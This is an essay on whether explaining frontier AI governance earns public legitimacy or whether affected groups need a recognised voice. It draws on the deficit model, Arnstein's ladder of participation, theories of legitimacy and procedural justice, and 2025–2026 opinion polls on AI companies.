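# Does explaining AI governance earn public legitimacy, or do affected groups need a recognised voice?

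## What it means to explain AI governance and to give people a voice in it

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, audits and agreements that control how developers build and release the most capable AI systems. It became an ordinary election issue in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the US midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Companies and governments often respond to public hostility by explaining their safeguards more fully. Others argue that the people who bear the burdens of AI need an acknowledged part in the decisions, however good the explanation. "Explain", "trust", "legitimate" and "voice" each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a speaker has in mind.

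### What an explanation can be about

An authority may explain how an AI system works, how people govern that system, or why they took a particular decision about it. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) describes a Dutch case that involved all three. The tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits, and the algorithm proved biased against ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. A parent under suspicion could ask three questions, and a full answer to one would not answer the others: how the algorithm scored her application, which officials checked its output and under what law, and why the office suspected her in particular.

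The same holds for a new frontier model. An engineer can describe how it produces text, a compliance officer can describe who tested it and who could have stopped the release, and a chief executive can say why the company released it despite a known weakness. Only the chief executive is justifying the release, and a listener can fully understand that justification and still reject it.

Most research on explanation and trust in AI concerns how AI systems work. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research and describes the evidence as mixed on whether making a system's internal processes easier to interpret raises trust in it. This is a useful warning against assuming that explanation builds trust, but it is only weak evidence about what happens when a company tells people about its auditors.

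### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone, and so to be vulnerable to what they do. Trustworthiness is whether they deserve that reliance. Everett and colleagues add that people can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction, seeing a safe system as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. They write about trust in machines, but the distinction also applies to companies and regulators. Survey answers about trust are an imperfect guide to what people will do. In one cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to either.

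People judge motives as well as competence. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. Good test results answer doubts about competence but do little to reassure someone who thinks the company is rushing to make money.

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. A person may think a court got a case wrong and still accept that the court had the right to decide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of legitimacy, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, from a normative one. Descriptive, or perceived, legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to make a decision, while normative legitimacy is whether it actually has that right.

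Philosophers disagree about what confers the right to govern. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For John Locke, political authority needs consent. An AI regulator with excellent engineers could meet Raz's condition without having the consent Locke requires. Bernard Williams held that a state must provide order and justify how it does so, which would make explanation part of legitimacy itself.

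Whether people accept an authority and whether it deserves acceptance are thus separate questions, and a poll can answer only the first.

Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes input (participation by the people), output (effective results for the people) and throughput (how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the governing process is). Explaining governance mostly affects throughput, although it may also publicise output. One view in the European literature is that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but a well-run process can make up for neither. If so, there is a limit to how much legitimacy transparency can add.

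*The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) applies the same scheme to surveys about AI. It finds that experts and affected groups often hold different views from the general public, and warns that superficial involvement risks a backlash.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people are hostile to a technology because they know too little about it, and that explaining it will remove the hostility. The name comes from the study of public understanding of science. Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* divides the classical version into three predictions: a one-way transfer of facts from experts to laypeople will fill gaps in knowledge, bring about the desired attitudes or behaviour, and increase trust. The first can come true while the others fail. For instance, messages about alcohol and cancer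 have changed what people believe about the risk without changing how much they drink.

Critics named the deficit model. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces the term to a draft paper that Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Later writers often blamed the Royal Society's 1985 Bodmer report for the idea itself, but Nerlich found no endorsement of it in the report. The report argued that scientists owe the public an account of their work and that better understanding would improve public decisions, but it expressly did not promise that people would reach the "right" ones. A colleague later pointed her to a passage that comes closer to endorsing the model, on the greater support for basic research among people who know more about it. The model is therefore partly a construction of its critics, and it would be unfair to attribute it to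 every company that publishes a safety report.

People do hold this view. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which Wang cites, 84% called the public's lack of knowledge a major problem for science.

The early evidence was mixed. A 1989 overview of survey research in *Nature* tentatively reported that better-informed people had more positive attitudes to science. Jon Turney's 1998 review found no clear correlation, and none at all on controversial topics. The best-known case against the model is Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where scientists tried to restrict hill farming after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The farmers felt that the scientists ignored local variations in the fallout and did not know how a hill farm works. More facts from the scientists could not have solved this, because the scientists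 lacked some of the knowledge that the farmers had. The case shows that hostility can have causes other than ignorance, but a single case cannot show how common this is.

British institutions drew a lesson from this and, after a House of Lords report in 2000, moved towards public dialogue. Wang notes that the new approach often kept the old aim of correcting a deficit in the public, except that institutions now saw the deficit as a lack of trust and hoped participation would fix it. An authority can therefore invite people to speak and still see them as the problem.

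### From informing to shared decision

The standard scale for telling these invitations apart comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on US urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, having been chief adviser on citizen participation in one of them, and ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The ladder has eight rungs:

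- Manipulation and therapy, which she calls non-participation: officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants.
- Informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism: citizens hear, speak or advise, while the powerholders keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control: citizens negotiate with officials, hold most of the seats, or run the programme.

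Informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, corresponds to information provision, one-way communication in which an authority tells the public what it does and why. Arnstein thought it could be the most important first step towards real participation, but she complained that officials often stopped there and provided no channel for feedback.

She describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot and available land. Most residents did not follow it, and federal observers could see that there were fairer options for the same money. The residents still endorsed the plan, so the explanation worked by the crude measure of whether people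 accepted the decision.

In two-way engagement, the public also speaks and the authority owes it an answer. Consultation, the fourth rung, often falls short of this. In New Haven, officials presented residents with a finished funding proposal and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Engagement went better in Denver, where planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

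A voice is recognised when it has an acknowledged role in the decision, which requires three things. First, the speakers need standing, meaning that the decider has accepted beforehand who may speak and for whom. Second, the decider must have a duty to reply to objections, saying what it did with them and why. Third, the decision must still be open, so that the speakers can influence it. In New Haven, influence was not possible. In Denver it was, but Arnstein's account mentions nothing that obliged the planners to listen, and a less attentive team could have gone ahead with its classes.

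A group can have a recognised voice without having a veto. Arnstein might well have placed many recognised voices on her fifth rung, placation, because the powerholders still decide. How much influence is enough remains disputed. She acknowledged that her scale had limits, since a real programme might need 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc.

That last caveat matters for AI because its harms fall unevenly. An affected group is made up of people who face a distinct harm or risk from a decision, such as workers in an occupation exposed to AI or the neighbours of a data centre. A body that represents the general public may include none of them.

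### What there is to explain in late 2026

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each would trigger. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that this can leave developers as the main assessors of the technology they create.

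The European Union's AI Act is binding. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, must document them, and makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states have moved first. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill with similar duties and protection for employees who disclose problems. Colorado moved in the opposite direction in May, replacing its 2024 act with a law based on notice. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State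 AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements". In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but its co-sponsor proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord names no common auditor or single test method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord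 on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027.

Some AI governance cannot be explained to the public because the government has kept it confidential. In September, a group of policy advocates asked the President to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier systems (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

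Nearly everything on this list concerns disclosure, testing or oversight by specialists. None of the accord's four layers gives a seat to workers, neighbours or any other affected group.

### Two claims that evidence could count against

The explanation claim is that when a body that governs AI tells people accurately what it does and why, they trust it more and accept its decisions more readily, including those they dislike. The accord relies on a similar idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the basic idea was to give the American people and the companies' customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Audits involve more than explanation, but they can give the public confidence only if someone tells people about them.

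The voice claim is that giving affected groups a recognised voice raises their acceptance beyond what explanation achieves, even when the decision and the information are the same. Chris Lehane of OpenAI came close to this claim in a statement published by Fortune (2026) in June, in which he called for safety frameworks informed by "broad stakeholder input" to promote accountability and public trust. In the quoted statement, he does not say who counts as a stakeholder or what happens to the input.

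The explanation claim would be weakened if researchers informed a random half of a sample and found that those people knew more than the rest but showed no more trust or acceptance. The voice claim would be weakened if participation in the process did not make people more willing to accept an unwelcome decision. A test of the voice claim has to hold outcome favourability (how far the decision gives a person what they wanted) constant, because people tend to like a procedure that has just gone their way. A conjoint experiment can do this by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure each feature's effect on the choice separately.

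Real events are harder to interpret. A minipublic is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and give a view. A deliberative poll surveys the members of such a group before and after, and ideally surveys a control group too. Since the members receive both information and a chance to be heard, we cannot tell which of the two caused a rise in trust.

Both claims could be true, or both false. The moral argument that affected people are owed a say, whether or not that increases trust, does not depend on either claim.

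### An invented example

Even an honest, well-written message has to pass several steps before it changes anyone's mind. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a company publishes a plain summary of its safeguards in a country of one million adults.

| Step | Share who pass | Adults remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached by the message | 20% of all adults | 200,000 |
| Understood it | 80% of those reached | 160,000 |
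| Believed it | 40% of those who understood | 64,000 |
| Changed their view of the company | 25% of those who believed | 16,000 |

Each share applies only to the people who passed the step before, so the shares multiply: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.016, or 1.6% of adults (16,000 people). If the company rewrites the summary so that everyone who sees it understands it, the total rises only to 20,000. If it instead leaves the text unchanged and doubles the share who believe it, the total rises to 32,000. With these numbers, credibility is the main limit, and better writing does not make the summary more credible.

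The result can also be worse than the table shows. If one in twenty of those who understood the summary discovers a danger they had never considered and turns against the company, that is 8,000 people, which halves the gain. An experiment that shows the text to every participant skips the first step and would record a gross effect of 8%, five times what the company would get in the country.

Participation has the same problem of scale. A minipublic of 100 people affects public opinion in a country of a million only if the others hear about it and believe that it could have changed the outcome.

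## The arguments for explanation and the arguments for a say

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) make the most developed case for explanation, in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*. They write about public bodies that use AI to make decisions, though they expect the argument to also apply to private companies. They address only perceived legitimacy, so an authority could follow their advice and win acceptance without deserving it.

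### Reasons instead of full transparency

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who lose out from a decision accept it more readily if they know the reasons for it and who is responsible.
2. A short public justification can give them both.
3. Opening the whole decision-making process to the public adds little and may backfire.
4. Therefore an authority that wants perceived legitimacy should, by default, publish justifications and keep the process itself fairly private.

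They illustrate the need for reasons with a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, in which an official types a claimant's details into a machine and reports only, "Computer says no." Showing the claimant the algorithm would hardly help. A bank clerk could do better by explaining that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral because a known share of borrowers with less have defaulted. The clerk could also pass on an appeal if the customer disagrees. Giving reasons also shows some respect to the person the decision goes against, which may make the decision easier to accept.

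The claim that full openness may backfire is more surprising. Officials who deliberate in front of an audience are reluctant to change their minds or ask questions that sound stupid, and decisions about AI require many such questions. Source code and training data contain far more than most readers can take in, and suspicious readers may conclude that the published code is not the real code. Others may be disappointed to see that real institutions tend to improvise. According to The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, Jenny de Fine Licht and other colleagues had already called the idea of a straightforward positive link between transparency and legitimacy naïve, although they also found that transparency can help. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would still let specialists such as auditors and researchers inspect the algorithms.

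Officials might decide for one reason and publish a better-looking one, which economists call window-dressing. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that officials who know they must justify a decision later will think harder before making it. They also cite Daniel Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union, who need serious arguments even in private. That evidence is less reassuring about AI companies, because a lobbyist has to persuade an official who can say no, whereas a company deciding whether to release its own model may have to persuade only its own staff.

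A more important condition appears in their paper only in parentheses. A justification is enough, they write, if "sufficient mechanisms for accountability are in place". They compare public oversight to a fire alarm, which people pull when something is obviously wrong, rather than a police patrol that watches all the time. But an alarm only helps if someone can act on it. The European Commission can act against the makers of general-purpose models, because it can fine them. Under the voluntary American accord, it is much less clear who would act. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* adds that public bodies often build automated systems with private firms, which spreads decisions across many organisations and lets companies shield their products behind trade secrets. Someone who has read an excellent justification may then still not know whom to hold responsible.

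With its condition attached, the argument seems sound for a case like the bank loan, where the bank has a rule, the customer can check her own figures against it, and the clerk takes appeals. The argument is weaker for choices about an AI system's purpose. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht themselves call the setting and weighting of a system's goals "highly political", and a person who rejects the goals gains little from a clear account of how officials ranked them.

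### One-way communication without a classroom

In *Beyond the deficit model*, Peters (2021) defends one-way communication on a different ground, arguing that people often want straight information and that giving it to them isn't insulting. Even where a channel allows debate, only a tiny minority of its audience uses it to debate. Communication becomes paternalistic when scientists treat laypeople as pupils and expect them to submit to scientific authority, and a one-way message can avoid both faults. In *Public engagement as rhetoric, persuasion as practice* (2023), Peters makes a complaint similar to Wang's, that much work on "engagement" is still about persuasion. Some of the methods, such as emotional appeals and likeable presenters, can hardly count as arguments between equals.

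Peters could be right about all of this even if explanation does nothing for trust. He shows that an authority may inform people without insulting them, which is weaker than the explanation claim.

Meyer is more suspicious of one-way communication. Meyer argues that people have regarded science communication as teaching for centuries, and that in public affairs this confuses citizens with pupils and makes political disagreement look like ignorance. Meyer and Peters partly agree, since Peters also rejects treating the public as pupils. A system card that lists a model's failures and lets readers judge them would probably satisfy him, but one meant mainly to calm people would not.

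Researchers also dispute how much the failure of the deficit model proves. Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, argue that the evidence shows only a weak relationship between textbook knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it. They see substantial evidence that other one-way messages, such as those about risks and benefits or trustworthiness, can change beliefs and feelings. Facts about who audits an AI company are not textbook science, so if Besley and Yeo are right, we can infer very little from the old studies of scientific literacy about whether explanations of AI governance will work.

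### Whether people want a say at all

Some political scientists doubt that most people want more of a role. In *Stealth Democracy*, a book on what Americans think of their government, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people often seem to demand more influence when they really want to stop decision makers from taking advantage of them. According to the publisher's summary, the book argues that most people have few policy preferences and would gladly leave decisions to knowledgeable people who are not out for themselves. Theiss-Morse (2002), in an article also called *Stealth Democracy*, adds that participation does not necessarily produce better decisions, a better political system or better people.

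Levine, in *who wants to deliberate?*, sets out the ranking of preferences that this implies. Government by disinterested, trustworthy elites comes first, direct votes to keep corrupt elites in check come second, and participation that takes a lot of talk and work comes last. If people do think this way, AI companies should focus on being competent and disinterested, and on showing it, and citizens' assemblies are mostly a distraction.

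However, the ranking matters only if disinterested elites are available. A company that makes money from releasing a model is not disinterested, and explaining its safeguards will not change that. People with the preferences Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe would then want some check on the company. An independent regulator could provide it without involving workers or neighbours. The stealth-democracy thesis is therefore a better argument against participation than against outside control.

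The evidence for it can also be disputed. In *Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy*, the chapter that draws this larger picture, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse admit to "interpretational liberties" that they had avoided in the previous two chapters. Levine reads a later national survey and experiment by Michael Neblo and colleagues as a challenge to the thesis. Someone who dislikes political meetings in general may still very much want to attend one about a data centre next door.

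### Who counts as affected

The best-known moral argument for a say is the all-affected principle. One version of it goes:

1. In a fair decision, the interests of everyone it affects count equally.
2. People cannot rely on others to protect their interests, so their interests will not count equally unless they have a say.
3. Therefore everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

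The second premise is the weak one. It is plausible when the decider profits from the decision, but less so when a conscientious, well-informed official acts for people who have no time to take part. On Raz's view of authority, such an official may already be legitimate.

The principle also makes it hard to decide who should have a say, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who had a say, so nobody can list the participants in advance. Goodin thought the most defensible solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which amounts to giving nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

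The claim that a decision affects almost everyone may be close to the truth for advanced AI, though it looks absurd for town planning. A model released in California could replace workers in Manila and help criminals attack a hospital in Leeds. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that the public for a general-purpose model keeps shifting and growing as new uses and effects emerge. A company could not compile a complete list of the people affected.

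If everyone is affected, the principle no longer singles anyone out, and elections or treaties might satisfy it better than a seat for a trade union. One way to keep the idea of an affected group useful is to make each person's influence proportional to her stake, so that translators would have more influence than occasional users over the rules for machine translation. Someone would still have to measure the stakes, and the groups would disagree about them. Another proposal gives a say only to the people a rule binds. But most AI rules bind developers, so the companies would have a strong claim to help write them and the neighbours of a data centre would have hardly any.

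Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, consider who should have a say in AI governance worldwide. They argue that the debate has focused on ethical principles and largely neglected political legitimacy. Because powerful states and corporations control the technology, which risks worsening existing inequalities, they argue that the people AI affects need inclusive institutions to influence its regulation. They also consider robust law essential, which a voluntary accord cannot supply. This is a good argument against leaving the decisions to those who make them now. But it does not show that each affected group needs its own seat, because the governments of poorer countries could speak for their citizens, provided that those governments had real influence and represented them.

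### What being heard might do

While the all-affected principle concerns what authorities owe people, procedural justice, a theory from social psychology, concerns what people will accept. It holds that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it gives them. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who founded the field in the 1970s, thought that people value a voice because it gives them some control over the result. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also see a hearing as evidence that the authority regards them as full members of the community.

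These accounts have different implications for an AI regulator. If people care about control, a consultation that cannot change anything will disappoint them. If they care about standing, a courteous hearing could raise acceptance even after the regulator has made its decision. That would help a regulator that only wants to avoid opposition, but it would also mean that acceptance doesn't prove people had real influence. Laboratory tests have tried to separate the effects of control and standing.

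Supporters of explanation can also draw on the theory. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht cite Tyler and Lind for the claim that an authority shows respect by giving reasons. If standing is what counts, explanation might supply some of it. A voice probably still adds something for people who have already received a proper explanation, though how much is an open question. A company that answers a specific objection at least acknowledges the person who raised it, which a general statement does not do.

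### Who should speak, and how

Those who want affected groups to have a say disagree about the form it should take. Some would give minipublics the power to make binding decisions. The German political theorist Hubertus Buchstein argues for this partly because members may lose motivation if their conclusions have no effect.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would then have to defer blindly to the minipublic. Her argument starts from the fact that members learn and change their minds, which supporters see as the minipublic's great merit. Members roughly resemble the population when they first meet, but after several weekends of evidence and discussion they may reach conclusions that most of the population rejects, especially on a prominent and divisive issue. A citizen who did not take part cannot vote the members out, and she can no longer trust them on the ground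 that they are like her, because she does not know what she would have thought in their place.

Defenders of minipublics reply that citizens take shortcuts of this kind all the time, since few people can study every public question. This is true, but it does not fully answer Lafont, because citizens can choose which party's advice to follow but not a minipublic. Lafont does accept that minipublics can usefully challenge majority opinion, warn politicians that they are ignoring the public, or raise an issue that others have missed. Her objection also has less force against spokespeople who answer to a membership, such as union leaders, who can lose the next union election if they agree to a bad deal on automation.

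Cohen and Suzor worry more about who controls minipublics than about giving them too much power. A company that runs its own consultation chooses the participants, sets the questions and decides what happens to the answers, so critics often see such exercises as attempts to gain legitimacy. An orderly discussion that aims at consensus can also hide that some people lost the argument or were left out. Opinion polls can miss problems that affect few people. Nearly everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, for example, but most people may never pay attention to a form of harassment that affects a small minority.

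Their remedy is public contestation, in which outsiders can challenge a company's decisions and the company is under pressure to respond. This requires that challengers can organise, that no single body holds all the power, and that challengers have information that does not come from the company. Explanation helps by giving people something to contest, but the company cannot be the only one explaining.

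Contestation suits conflicts of values, because nobody has to pretend to agree. But organising takes money, time and expertise, as Cohen and Suzor acknowledge, so the groups that contest most will often be those that already have all three. A system in which anyone can reopen any decision may also never settle anything, and Cohen and Suzor accept that the public should not be able to contest every decision to the same degree. That brings back the difficulty of deciding who is affected and by how much.

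### Whether more trust is the right aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to treat a rise in trust as a success, as much of the debate does. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of the people who plainly trusted too much when they handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

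Some invented figures show how raising public trust can make it less accurate. Suppose that five of ten AI developers deserve trust. The public trusts four of those five and one of the others, so it judges eight of the ten correctly. After an industry-wide advertising campaign, it trusts all five deserving developers and four of the undeserving ones. The number of trusted developers has risen from five to nine, which would look like an improvement in a poll that asked only about trust, but the number of correct judgements has fallen from eight to six.

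Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, warn of "manufactured trust", which authorities produce when they try to maximise citizens' confidence in AI whether or not the systems work. They also argue that some healthy scepticism helps protect fairness and accountability. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, summarise Busuioc and Maggetti's 2026 article on the subject as a case for calibrated trust, which rests on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, makes a related criticism of the language of "trustworthy AI". She argues that lawmakers who treat trustworthiness as a property of the system overlook the power of the corporations behind it and the vulnerability of everyone else.

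*Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) argues that governments cannot govern a new technology effectively without public trust. A regulator that deserved trust but lacked it would struggle, and nobody would gain from that. This is a reason to want the public to trust good regulators, which O'Neill also wants.

An explanation meets her standard if it helps people tell a careful developer from a careless one. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* likewise argues that audit is relevant to trust only because a good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. By that standard, the public would learn little from AI auditors who published only good news. Giving people a say can fail in the same way. A company could run an excellent citizens' assembly and still leave its members trusting the company more than it deserves. An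 assembly might do this more easily than a brochure, because members would feel that someone had listened to them.

### When a say might be necessary

Explanation is surely enough for some decisions, such as how often a company backs up its test logs, which hardly anyone wants to vote on. The arguments above suggest six conditions under which explanation might not be enough. These are hypotheses, and they support a say for different reasons. Under some, people would have a moral claim to a say. Under others, a say would improve the decision. The rest mainly affect whether people will accept the decision.

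- **The burden falls mainly on one group.** The neighbours of a data centre may have to live with noise and higher electricity bills while its benefits go to users elsewhere. An explanation can satisfy the majority without doing anything for the people who pay. Compensation is an alternative to a say here, though somebody has to decide how much is enough, and the neighbours will want to be involved in that too.

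- **The effects are irreversible.** The fire alarm that de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht describe assumes that the authority can correct its mistakes afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs in order to run it, cannot recall the copies. Objections to that decision count for something only if they come first. Still, irreversibility could equally justify a strict expert regulator.

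- **The dispute is about values.** *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again* argues that scepticism about science is often really about values and worldviews, and that more evidence does not help in such cases. A parent who thinks it wrong for a child to have an artificial friend may know exactly how the safeguards work.

- **The people affected know something that the decider does not.** The Cumbrian sheep farmers did, and so did the residents in Denver who relied on their local shopkeepers for credit. Even an authority with no interest in legitimacy would gain by listening to them. This is an argument for two-way engagement, however, and a few good interviews might be enough.

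- **People already distrust the decider.** Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can be justified when the context gives a person good reason to think that others are using a system against her interests. Someone in that position will discount whatever the authority tells her. Unfortunately, she may discount its invitation to a meeting as well, unless the authority gives up some control beforehand, for example by letting an independent body run the process.

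- **There is no way to opt out.** The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that dissatisfied people can either leave or complain. A user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. A parent whose tax office scores her with an algorithm cannot switch to another tax office, and a translator cannot easily leave the labour market, so complaint is all they have.

These conditions often occur together. A large data centre, for example, is hard to undo and puts concentrated burdens on its neighbours, who cannot escape it without moving house. If the neighbours reject a careful explanation, their case alone will not show which condition was responsible.

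## What surveys show about hostility, knowledge and the wish for a say

Most people in Britain now have a low opinion of AI companies, and about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Polls can measure these attitudes and record what people say would reassure them, but they are a poor guide to whether it would.

### How hostile people are

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the negative share at 59%. According to etailment's *KI-Unternehmen* (2026), the negative share in the same poll was 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies.

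The exact ranking deserves little weight. When YouGov (2026) asked 2,051 British adults about three other sectors in June, 57% were unfavourable to social media companies, seven points fewer than in the later poll. YouGov told respondents to consider each sector's organisations, products and general operations together. An unfavourable answer to such a question could come from someone who hates the product or someone who distrusts the executives.

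But hostility to AI companies seems to have risen quickly. In January 2025 YouGov (2025) asked a similar question about companies that create AI models. If the published shares follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 40% of respondents had an unfavourable view. A rise of 19 points in under two years is too large to be sampling error, although the change in wording could explain part of it.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of U.S. adults are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% are more excited than concerned, and 37% feel both equally. Most of the rise in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, but the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited has kept rising and is now 55%.

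Other measures have gone down as well as up. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), which covers the same survey, puts distrust among people under 30 at 79%. Some of this distrust probably has little to do with AI, since Gallup (2026) also found that 41% of Americans trust businesses to act in society's best interest.

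Global opinion is less gloomy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, cites an Ipsos survey in which 52% of respondents said AI products made them nervous, but 59%, up four points in a year, said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Many people must therefore hold both views. Wariness is also milder than hostility. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose as many words as they liked for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

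These polls ask about different things:

| Survey | Question | Sample | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, Britain | How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies that create AI models? | 5,697 adults | 13 January 2025 |
| Pew Research Center, United States | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? (paraphrased) | 3,488 adults | 22–28 June 2026 |
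| Gallup, United States | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 3,270 adults | 4–11 May 2026 |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, 30 countries | Do you agree that products and services using AI make you nervous? (paraphrased) | 23,216 adults | 21 March–4 April 2025 |

### What people say would help

The most useful British evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a survey of over 4,000 British adults in November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a second wave of 3,513 UK residents. In that wave, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first. Procedures for appealing against an AI-based decision would reassure 65%, and more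 information about how AI had contributed to the decision would reassure 61%.

So information is popular, but slightly less popular than appeals or laws. An appeal gives people a say in a decision that affects them, but only after it has been made. A government could pass strict AI laws without explaining much or consulting anyone. Respondents wanted outside control over companies: 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product, and over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee safety.

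American survey results partly support explanation. In a 2024 Gallup survey of 5,835 adults, reported by HR Dive, 57% said companies should be transparent about how they use AI in their business, and no other remedy got more than 34%. However, only about a quarter wanted companies to communicate what they were doing to reduce the risks, which is roughly what a safety framework or a system card does. People may care more about learning where a company uses AI on them than about hearing how carefully it tested the model.

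Many Americans also want people to keep control of particular decisions. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that many would accept AI in healthcare only if a human reviewed its work. Respondents were least willing to let AI decide insurance claims. A patient who wants a doctor to make the final decision is asking for a different arrangement, which a better explanation of the current one would not give her.

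### What people know about the rules

Pollsters often ask people how much they know about AI, but the available evidence on how much they know about its regulation is indirect. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% knew that AI was used to assess welfare benefits. Someone who has never heard of a system is unlikely to know which rules apply to it. Stanford HAI reports that more than a third of Americans polled were unsure whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough, though some of them may have understood the issue and not made up their minds.

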